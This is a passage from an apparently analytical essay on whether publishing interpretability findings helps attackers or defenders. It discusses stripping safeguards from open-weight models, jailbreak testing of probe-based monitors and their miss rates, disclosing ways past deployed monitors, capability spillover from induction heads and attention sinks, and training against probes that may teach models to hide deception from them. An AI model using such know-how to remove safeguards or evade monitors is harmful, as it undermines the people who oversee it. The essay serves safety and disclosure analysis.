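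Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to retrain one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the model's developer. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such text models already exist. The largest models are harder to strip because retraining or even running them takes a lot of computing power.

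Some models have few safeguards to remove. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones in cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

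### What interpretability adds

Retraining a model to remove its safeguards is already cheap, so interpretability can't save an attacker much money. It might help someone who lacks the skill to retrain a model, but that person can usually download a copy with the safeguards already removed. The remaining gain is that such copies of new models might appear sooner.

Suppose ten people are able and willing to remove a new model's safeguards and share the result, and each would finish at a random time, after ten days on average. The first copy would appear after about a day. If published findings raised the number of people from ten to 50, it would appear after about five hours. Everyone who wants a copy would get it 19 hours earlier, but the number of people who end up with one would hardly change. Nobody seems to have measured how interpretability compares with plain retraining in cost, skill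 or speed, so this example gives a reason to think the marginal risk is small but doesn't establish it.

The argument also depends on safeguards being easy to remove. If developers made it cost millions of dollars to remove safeguards by retraining, a paper explaining a cheap workaround would do serious damage. The marginal risk of publishing is low today largely because the safeguards on open models are poor, and it will rise if they improve.

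Another problem is that each release changes the baseline for judging the next. Before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on dangerous biology, chemistry and cyber tasks. These versions gave no more help than existing open models, and the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. The test is sensible, though the company ran it on its own product. But once Inkling is public, the next model will be compared with it too. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total. A collaboration that publishes hundreds of small findings should therefore also assess their combined risk.

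### Do findings carry over to closed models?

Someone using a closed model can send it text but can't change its activations. Even if a feature found in an open model had an exact counterpart in a closed one, a user who knew where it was couldn't switch it off. The more realistic worry is that people could use open models to find weaknesses to exploit in closed ones through text alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, since nobody monitors what they do with a downloaded copy. It cites one source for this and doesn't estimate how often it works. A company that trains its open and closed models in much the same way has more reason to worry than one whose closed model doesn't resemble any open model. The filters that a company runs around its closed model may also block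 attacks that exploit a weakness in the model itself.

There is better evidence about which internal findings carry over between open models. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations to detect something such as a harmful request. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, with between 32 and a million labelled examples each. They measured a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a harmless example above a harmful one. With plenty of labels, the error followed

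$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the model's size in billions of weights and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted for each family, task and type of probe. In a test of telling true statements from false ones, $\alpha$ was 0.22 for the Qwen2.5 family, so doubling the model's size multiplied the error by $2^{-0.22}$, or about 0.86. The same formula fitted the other four families, but doubling the size multiplied the error by anything from 0.76 to 0.93. Researchers also have to train a new probe for each model.

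So the method and the general pattern carried over, but the numbers and the probes did not. This agrees with the Dallas experiments, where three models all had a Texas step but in different places. Developers of closed models have also used probes successfully, which suggests that at least the method carries over to those models. There is much weaker evidence that a particular feature or circuit in an open model helps anyone attack a closed one.

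### Monitors that read activations

Probes are the clearest defensive use of model internals so far. In the simplest kind, the estimated probability that a conversation is harmful, judged at token $t$, is

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b).$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at that token, $W$ is a list of weights learned from labelled conversations, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe on a Gemma model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitoring model with four billion weights would need about eight billion operations per token.

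Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built a two-stage monitor for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe scores every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a language model trained to recognise harmful content, and the system combines both scores. The combination works well partly because the mistakes of the probe and the language model are more independent than those of two language models. In a month-long trial run in the background on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations and the full system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier design in which a language model read everything.

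Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get past the system. They found one high-risk flaw, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers of an older system had found 13 such flaws in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The new system uses much less compute and is probably at least as robust, but one flaw is too few to show how much more robust it is.

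Google DeepMind's results are more mixed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the monitors that Google now runs on Gemini. The probe they selected had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. On very long inputs, it missed 3% of attacks, while a simple averaging probe missed 99%. But it missed 42% of attacks that another language model had disguised, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

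Open research can help here without giving attackers much. For the Gemini tests, security experts put together harmless security questions that resembled attacks. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%. Volunteers who know a field could write many more such questions, in more languages, and publishing them is safe.

However, probes mainly protect hosted models, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the probe, like any other filter. Interpretability therefore helps most in defending closed models, while attackers can use it most easily on open ones.

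### Safeguards that survive retraining

Open models need safeguards built into their weights. One approach is to train a model so that harmful behaviour is hard to restore by retraining. Developers often report that their methods withstand hostile retraining on thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues find that the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency.

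Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data with text about hazardous biology removed. They used a list of key terms to flag suspect documents, and in one version they then used a small classifier to choose which of these to keep in the final part of training. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

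The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back to the filtered models. The safeguard held up through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after ordinary training could withstand. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. This is the strongest measured result for any safeguard on open weights, but the models were small and the tests used quiz questions as a stand-in for dangerous ability. The results may also depend on how developers do the filtering. Casper and colleagues mention a version that did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and suggest that filtering works better for whole areas of science than for attitudes such as a willingness to refuse.

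A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a web search. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second technique, circuit breaking, could prevent this. It trains the model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. On its own, though, it wore off quickly when they retrained the model on harmless articles, so an ordinary business might remove it by accident. None of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood every combination of attacks.

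Published internals don't weaken the filtering itself, because even a perfect understanding of a model can't help anyone extract knowledge that the model never acquired. Interpretability may also help extend the approach. Casper and colleagues suggest studying models that lack knowledge of a subject to design better ways of removing that knowledge from other models. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, which share an architecture, so volunteers could start comparing them now.

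### What different publications give away

The risk of publishing depends on what an attacker could find out anyway. Nobody has measured this for each kind of publication, so the entries below are judgements.

| Publication | Help in stripping an open model | Help in attacking a closed model | Use for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General method | Little, since retraining already works | Little without the weights | Developers can build monitors for their own models |
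| Feature dictionary for an open model | Some, by narrowing the search | Very little, unless the models are closely related | Outsiders can study what the model represents |
| Label on a safety-relevant feature | Some, for one model | Very little | A starting point for a monitor |
| Map of a deployed model's defences | None | Potentially a lot | Outsiders can check the company's claims |

Withholding the label on a safety-relevant feature achieves little once the feature dictionary is public, because a language model can label the feature again. Withholding the dictionary too only delays people until someone with the weights and enough compute trains another. The developer's decision to release the weights matters most. A collaboration that studies a public model adds to the risk mainly by saving people work.

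A map of a closed model's defences is different, because outsiders can't easily make one themselves. The one high-risk flaw that testers found in Anthropic's monitor took 30 hours to discover, and a list of known gaps could save an attacker most of that time. Companies can still publish some information about their defences. Cunningham and colleagues describe the design of their monitor, and Kramár and colleagues report how often theirs misses each kind of attack. Others can learn from the design and compare the miss rates, but both would help an attacker far less than the exact requests that got through.

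### Patches and downloads

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have replaced every copy of gpt-oss-120b this way, because it is an open-weight model. People were downloading it more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but someone who wants the flaw will keep using the old one.

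When a collaboration should publish a weakness depends partly on whether the model is hosted or downloadable. If it is hosted, telling the company privately and waiting gives it time to fix the problem for everyone. If it is downloadable, waiting doesn't fix the copies people already have, although it may give businesses that use the model time to add their own protections. It is best to find such a weakness before the weights are released, but Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from hostile retraining before release.

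If a volunteer posts a way past a company's monitor in a public repository, deleting the post won't remove the copies, just as withdrawing a model's weights doesn't remove copies already downloaded. The curl project handles minor flaws in public and serious ones in private, which is a reasonable approach to follow. Methods, dictionaries for public models, failed replications and nearly all labels can stay public by default. A working way past a deployed monitor, or past a safeguard that had withstood retraining, should go first to the people who can fix it, under whatever access rules the project has. Contributors need to know this before they start, because if a project shows every upload immediately, a maintainer who notices the problem an hour later may be too late.

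## How interpretability findings feed into stronger models

A finding that is no use to an attacker may still help a company build a stronger model. Capability spillover is a gain in model capabilities from research done for safety or understanding. The argument that interpretability causes it is that engineers who can see why a machine fails can usually improve it, and AI developers still work largely by trial and error.

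The opposing claim is that interpretability findings have hardly ever led to stronger models. In the discussion under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the best-known example, one researcher wrote that several papers had credited interpretability, but that it had produced "no real capabilities advances", especially none that lasted as models grew. To test both claims, it helps to ask who used a finding, whether the result went into a leading model, how much that model improved, and whether developers would have made the same improvement without the finding.

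### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorp Vane, and "Zorp" appears again many pages later. The name was not in the model's training data, but the model can predict "Vane" by looking back at what followed "Zorp" the first time.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described how two heads do this together. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Vane" records that "Zorp" came before it. When the model reaches the second "Zorp", the induction head finds the position with that record and makes "Vane" a more likely next token. The induction head has to be in a later layer because it uses what the first head has written. Olsson and colleagues argued that this kind of mechanism accounts for most of a language model's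 ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

### H3 and Hyena

That December, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used induction to diagnose a rival to attention. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models instead read the tokens in order and keep a memory of fixed size:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

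Here $u_i$ is the input at token $i$, $x_i$ is the memory after that token, $y_i$ is the output, and training sets the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. The computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but these models predicted language worse than attention-based models did.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested two-layer models on two tasks. In the first, based on induction heads, the model had to recall the token that had followed a special marker. The attention model scored 100%, while two older state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Guessing would score 5%. In the second task, associative recall, the model was given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a" again, and had to answer "2". S4D scored 86% and Gated State Spaces scored 78%.

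Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models were bad at remembering what came after a particular token and at comparing tokens far apart. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both:

$$\text{output} = Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three versions of the input, as in attention, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The shift memory delays $K$ by a token, so the layer still has "a" when it reads "2". Multiplying by $V$ links "a" to "2", and the diagonal memory stores the pair for the rest of the text. When "a" returns, multiplying by $Q$ retrieves the "2". The shift plays roughly the role of the early head in an induction circuit, and the last multiplication that of the later head. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the puzzles.

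It also did better on ordinary text. The researchers trained several models with about 125 million weights each on the same amount of data and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer, with attention in every layer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces plus two attention layers | 19.8 |
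| H3 plus two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 beat the older layers by at least 3 points without attention, but it beat Gated State Spaces by only 0.2 when both models had two attention layers. Most of the hybrid's lead over the Transformer could therefore be achieved by combining attention and state space layers, without knowing about induction heads.

A successor called Hyena followed in 2023. Its developers wrote that it "would not have been possible without" earlier work, including research on the mechanisms of Transformers, and they cited Olsson and colleagues.

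Neither design caught on under its own name. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the layer types in 101 language models and has no category for H3 or Hyena. But 22 of the models use a related idea, seven with layers of the Mamba or mLSTM type and 15 with a combination of attention and newer linear layers. Tri Dao, who co-led the work on H3, later co-created Mamba, which simplified the H3 layer. Gated DeltaNet, which makes up three-quarters of the attention layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5, combines a mechanism from Mamba's second version with an older rule for overwriting memory, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*. The similar layer in Moonshot's Kimi K3 also uses short convolutions (hfviewer), which mix each token with the few before it and may do part of what H3's shift did.

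Research on induction heads influenced leading open-weight models through a long series of steps, and other research contributed at every one. Developers already wanted cheaper attention for long texts, and they were testing networks on associative recall by 2014. Interpretability probably gave them a good diagnosis somewhat earlier than they would otherwise have had it. It also gave researchers induction as a test, which they still build benchmarks around, such as *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026).

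### Attention sinks

In the summer of 2023 Guangxuan Xiao, an intern at Meta, was trying to make language models handle very long conversations. To save memory, he kept the stored results for only the most recent tokens. His account of the work, MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, reports that the model began producing nonsense as soon as the first tokens were dropped, though these were often just a start marker or a word like "the".

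Xiao plotted where the heads of Llama-2 put their attention and found that, in most layers, a large share went to those first tokens. The reason is in the formula for attention. If $z_j$ is a head's score for token $j$, the weight it gives that token is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

and the weights always add up to 1. A head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its attention somewhere, and in training it settles on the first tokens. Xiao called them attention sinks. Removing them had forced each head to spread that attention over tokens that mattered.

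His fix was to keep the first four tokens permanently, along with the recent ones. Models then stayed stable over four million tokens (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023)), though they still couldn't use the text dropped in between. By January 2024 Intel, Hugging Face and NVIDIA had added the method to their software.

Developers then began changing attention itself. That same year Evan Miller had proposed adding 1 to the bottom of the fraction, so that a head could give almost no attention to anything. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a version in which each head learns the size of the extra term, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains:

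$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k} + e^{s}}$$

Suppose a head gives 1,000 tokens a score of 0 each. Normally, their weights add up to 1. If the head has learned $s = 10$, the weights add up to about 0.04, so the head contributes very little.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls the term "similar to" Miller's proposal and attention sinks. MIT HAN Lab makes the stronger claim that OpenAI attributes the design to Xiao's research. The model card explains the change in one sentence and reports no measured gain. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same formula and cites both OpenAI and Xiao, so at least two leading developers have knowingly built on the finding.

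### The gate and its gains

Alibaba's Qwen team used a different remedy and measured its effects much more thoroughly. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the team multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of learned numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. The gate can reduce a head's output when it isn't useful, so the head no longer has to direct attention to a sink. In a model with 15 billion weights, the share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

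The gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. Spending the same number of extra weights on more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953 and did not improve the MMLU score. In another comparison, a high learning rate made training collapse without the gate but not with it. The gate also helped with long texts. On the RULER benchmark at 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7, according to Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*

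Several current models have such gates:

- Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, has 16 layers of gated attention and 48 of Gated DeltaNet (SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*).
- Kimi K3 has 24 gated attention layers among its 93 (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, combines the gate with a sparser form of attention, as Raschka, in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, notes.
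- Trinity Large, from early 2026, has a similar gate, which also made its training more stable (Raschka, in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*).

Outsiders can't check whether Claude, Gemini or GPT-6.2 Astra use anything similar, because their makers keep the designs private.

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Kimi K3 fourth of 580 models. The claim that no such advance survives in large models is therefore out of date, at least for studies of model internals in general. It is unclear how much the gate contributed. Moonshot says it trained K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that the company credits two other changes to the architecture, a sparser design, and better data and training recipes.

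It is also unclear how much research on sinks contributed to the gate. Gates have been common in neural networks since the 1990s, and Qiu and colleagues studied them to learn what they do in attention. They attribute the benefit to the gate making the computation less linear and often shutting off a head's output. One of their comparisons suggests that removing the sink accounts for little of the benefit. When all heads shared the same gate values, 30.1% of attention still went to the first token, yet perplexity fell to 5.801, achieving about 85% of the full improvement. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) also calls the reason for the gains "still unclear".

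Developers would probably have found these changes without Xiao. Miller made his proposal the same summer, researchers had seen a similar pattern in the older model BERT, and others at Meta were finding it in vision models. Xiao was also trying to extend conversations, not to make AI safer. His work shows that looking inside a model can help improve it, but it is weaker evidence that research done for safety has the same effect.

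### Training on a model's internals

Some companies now pursue this effect as a business. Goodfire's approach, which it calls "intentional design", is to use interpretability to predict what a model will learn from its data, then intervene during training to change what the model learns. The company offers a platform for this called Silico.

Its first demonstration, reported in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), aimed to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make with confidence. Gemini 2.5 first checked claims by the open-weight model Gemma 3 12B against the web, and the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to predict the verdicts. During further training, these probes flagged doubtful claims, Gemma wrote a correction or a retraction, and other probes graded it, with the grade serving as Gemma's reward.

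Goodfire's post about the work, *Features as Rewards*, reports 58% fewer hallucinations and no loss on standard benchmarks. Training took about 360 steps and cost $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini as the grader. But the 58% is for the whole system, in which the probes still run and Gemma chooses the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only about 10 percentage points came from Gemma itself making fewer false claims. With the same monitoring and corrections, the untrained model already had roughly 31% fewer hallucinations.

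Interpretability tools also help developers debug models. Natural language autoencoders, for example, led Anthropic to the training data behind an early Claude model's wrong-language answers. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* suggests that similar tools might have helped OpenAI investigate the flattering version of GPT-4o before release, because some testers had already felt that something was off. This is a guess, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools. Neither example includes a measured gain in capability, but a developer who can find bad training data faster will presumably build better models.

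### Spoiling the check

A separate worry is that training on a model's internals can make the tools for inspecting them unreliable. If a developer rewards a model for scoring low on a probe that detects deception, the model can learn either to stop deceiving or to represent deception in a way the probe doesn't recognise. The score falls in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell them apart. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". His rule is to train only on a model's final output and use methods of inspecting its reasoning only for checking. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* applies the same objection to Goodfire.

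Goodfire answers that its probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so training can't directly adjust the activations they see, only the text. The same probes also still worked on the trained model. This is encouraging, but it comes from one short training run on factual errors. A model under strong pressure to hide something might behave differently.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defends this research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training rewards a proxy for good behaviour, and that nobody has shown internals to be a worse proxy than outputs. He expects training against a fixed probe to do limited damage, since a developer can probably train a new probe later. He is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because that keeps pushing the model towards activations that no probe can read. He also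 doubts that interpretability is yet a good enough check on models for losing it to matter much, and says he knows of no lie detector he trusts.

Nanda's critics reply that a check is valuable as long as it is independent of training, and that companies will adopt whatever works unless somebody proves it harmful first. The two sides also disagree about how soon this could happen. Nanda thinks changing leading companies' training systems would be a "massive pain", while one critic estimated that he could add a probe's score to the reward in a few days. Nanda conceded that this version would be easier.

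A collaboration could use open-weight models to help settle whether training against one probe also defeats other detection methods. One group would train a model against a probe, and others who had not seen that probe would try to detect the same behaviour by different means. If they succeeded, the training would have made only that probe less reliable.

### The defender's advantage

Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, has argued that interpretability mostly helps the people trying to make AI safe. He borrowed the idea from biosecurity. Research on walls helps defenders more than attackers, while research on making viruses more dangerous helps attackers more. Better ventilation and protective equipment are especially attractive because nobody has to create a new danger to develop them. Hobbhahn thought general interpretability methods, such as tracing circuits, favoured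 defenders more clearly than a deep understanding of one phenomenon. He expected the advantage to disappear where people understand a system well enough to improve it but not well enough to know why the improvement works, which describes the gate in attention fairly well.

A participant in the case study discussion argued that interpretability research was probably doing net harm, because many more people work on making models capable than on making them safe, and their problem is easier. If a finding is useful to one in 100 of 1,000 safety researchers and one in 200 of 20,000 capability researchers, it helps ten safety researchers and 100 capability researchers, even though it is twice as likely to help any given safety researcher. Another participant replied that counting uses is misleading. If there are already many ways to improve capability, one more may add little, but the first workable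 way to solve a safety problem could be very valuable.

The first participant also reversed Hobbhahn's ranking of research. He thought general exploration mostly turns up capability improvements, because there are more of those to find, so researchers should study something narrow that bears on safety, such as a model's values. The opposing view was that narrow work can only solve problems people already know about. Induction heads give the first participant's view some support, since they were found through broad exploration and mainly helped designers of new architectures. But the probes built to monitor Claude and Gemini also rely on general knowledge of how activations represent concepts.

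### Whether a crowd makes it worse

If more people study models, they will notice more odd behaviour, and publishing what they find lets every developer try using it. One intern found attention sinks just by plotting some attention weights in a model anyone could download. But a crowd might find little that developers can use, because volunteers mostly study small or old models.

The evidence for that second view is mixed. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the gate's effect in models with about a million weights, so a volunteer working at that size would have missed its value. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in that 2019 model to three interacting parts. It also reports that models lacking any one of those parts still develop sinks, so a fix designed for GPT-2's circuit may not work elsewhere. However, induction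 heads appear even in two-layer models, and H3 started from puzzles that a two-layer model can solve. Small models can therefore still suggest a change, even though they are a poor guide to how much it will help.

Testing a design change also costs far more than suggesting one. Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants, many of them in models with 15 billion weights, to find which gate worked best. Few volunteers could afford that. Most of what a crowd produces, such as labels, replications and circuit diagrams for a particular model, gives a developer little to test. Nanda, commenting on the case study, thought that interpretability was still far from dangerous in this respect and that newcomers worried about it too much. The risk could grow if AI agents can turn published suggestions into tested designs at low cost.

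A researcher inside an AI company can bring a finding straight to the people who train its models. Qiu and colleagues published the gate in May 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which uses it, that September. OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared almost two years after Xiao's paper. Two cases can't establish a rule, but the shorter delay is to be expected when the same company does the research and the training. A company can also keep such a gain to itself, so the known cases probably understate spillover inside companies. Closing a volunteer project would not prevent that spillover.

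Publication affects how far a gain spreads more than whether it happens. Alibaba published the gate and released models with it, and within about 14 months its competitor Moonshot had a gate in a model with 2.8 trillion weights. If Alibaba had kept the gate secret, its Qwen models would still have improved, but Moonshot's Kimi models might have improved later.

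## Who gets access to what

Alibaba could have kept its attention gate secret because it controlled both the research and the models. A volunteer project works in public, so its members have to agree in advance who will see what. They can choose options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Access | Who decides | What outsiders can check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Whoever made the finding | Everything, if they can run the model | Nobody can take a mistake back |
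| Delayed publication | The finder, often with the company affected | Nothing at first, then everything | Someone else publishes first, or the date keeps moving |
| Remote experiments without the weights | Whoever runs the server | Only what the server allows | Users reconstruct the weights, or the host blocks awkward experiments |
| Sharing within a vetted network | The members | Nothing, unless they are members | A member leaks, or the group stops hearing criticism |
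| Assessors inside a company | The company, by contract | The assessors' conclusions and the evidence the company clears | The company limits what the assessors see or publish |

### Delays, servers and secrets

Delaying publication is useful if somebody can fix a problem in the meantime. The seven principles that OpenAI published for outside safety assessors in September 2026 include time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. If a finding makes models stronger, there is nothing to fix, so a delay only postpones its effects, and perhaps not for long. If the chance of other researchers making the same discovery stays constant over time, and they would take six months on average, there is a 39% chance that they make it within three months.

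Remote experiments let outsiders test a model without downloading it. The National Deep Inference Fabric already offers them for open-weight models, whose weights are public anyway. With a closed model, the host would have to be careful about what the server returns, because it can reveal the weights. An MLP begins by multiplying a list of activations by a matrix of weights. If the list has 4,096 entries, a user who sees the numbers before and after this step for about 4,096 suitable tokens (roughly ten pages of text) can solve for the whole matrix, apart from rounding errors. Even ordinary customer access can leak weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) recovered a layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20.

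A safer server would return only summaries, such as how far the probability of "Austin" fell when the user suppressed the Texas features. These would be enough to replicate many steering experiments. The host would also have to examine the programs that users send, because a limit on the amount of data returned could still let through a dictionary of 16,000 features for lists of 4,096 numbers, which takes up only about 130 megabytes.

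Adding members to a vetted network makes a leak more likely, by the same arithmetic that favoured a crowd in Gowers's argument. If each of 50 members has a 1% chance of leaking a finding in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 40%. With 200 members it is 87%. The risk also grows with time, so a network can keep a finding secret for a few months much more easily than for several years.

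### The argument over publishing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that the effects of openness depend on what developers disclose. Sharing code and scientific results spreads the benefits of AI in the short run, but later it could tighten competition so that the leading developer cannot pause for safety work without losing its lead. He was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and developers' goals. Interpretability is hard to place in this scheme because the same finding can be both a safety technique and a scientific result about how to build models.

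Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little from something they would have discovered anyway or cannot use. Defenders gain if the publication leads to a fix they can distribute. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders more because the vendor can send everyone a patch. They warned against automatically assuming the same of AI research, since many of AI's harms have no comparable patch.

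In April 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan applied similar reasoning to interpretability and concluded that no general rule would work. They proposed weighing how much each finding helps alignment, the effort to make models do what their developers intend, against how much it could advance capabilities. They recommended publishing work widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and first showing riskier work to a few trusted people and organisations. They also warned that a record of harmless papers is poor evidence that the next will be harmless, because they expected a small number of publications to have most of the impact.

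The test requires a difficult forecast. Someone reading about induction heads in early 2022 would have had to foresee H3. Hobbhahn and Chan also thought it likely that better tools would help alignment and capabilities roughly in proportion, which would make the test least decisive for the most important findings.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in the same period that interpretability researchers should keep their work closed if it could significantly advance capabilities. He supported the research and thought that closing it immediately would hinder its growth. But he expected that if the field got far enough to make AI safe, it would find serious capability improvements along the way. He wanted a network of people from different organisations who would share freely with one another and commit not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He also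 thought it much more important to close research aimed directly at stronger models.

Choosing members for Soares's network would be difficult. Anthropic publishes some of the most influential interpretability research and also builds leading models. One of its researchers could promise not to advance capabilities, but could hardly make that promise for colleagues. Excluding company staff would remove many of the people who know most about the subject. A commenter also worried that if cautious researchers held back, the field would be left to people less concerned about safety.

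Other researchers disagreed about what to do before a dangerous finding appears. One whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted wanted to set up confidentiality agreements and secure ways to communicate early, because building them in an emergency would waste time. Stephen Casper thought that research too risky to publish was often better left undone. His approach avoids leaks, but researchers can follow it only if they recognise the danger at the start.

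The best reply to Soares came from a commenter who argued that much of interpretability is software, which improves through thousands of small changes by its users, whereas the case for secrecy treats the field as a search for one great insight. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everybody could then look inside their models fairly easily. The six months was a guess, but the point about software has held up. Lin found errors in other people's interpretability tools because he could run them all and compare their results.

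Soares's argument matters less for labels and replications than for the occasional insight that applies to almost any model. The spread of attention gates has made such insights harder to dismiss than they were in 2023.

Secrecy also makes it harder to check a company's safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements they cannot examine. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a company's training may have taught its model to game the tests. She therefore thinks talk of auditors verifying safety claims is premature given the state of the science.

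Claims about model internals are especially hard for outsiders to judge. A reader can decide whether a model's answers seem deceptive, but evaluating a circuit diagram takes technical knowledge and access to the model. Some researchers therefore prefer tests of behaviour. Others reply that a model might one day reason in activations that people can't read, which would make evidence from inside the model essential. If they are right, outside access to internals will become more important.

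### When genomics restricted its data

The Bermuda Principles made the human genome sequence public within a day, but medical studies raised a privacy problem. These studies compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of positions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stored the data in a database called dbGaP. Researchers had to apply to see individual participants' records. Anyone could download the pooled results, such as the percentage of patients with a certain DNA letter at a certain position, because an average over a thousand people seemed to reveal nothing about any of them.

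Nils Homer and colleagues (2008) showed that it could. Someone who already had a person's DNA profile could work out whether that person was in the pool. For each position $j$, they calculated

$$D_j = |y_j-p_j| - |y_j-m_j|.$$

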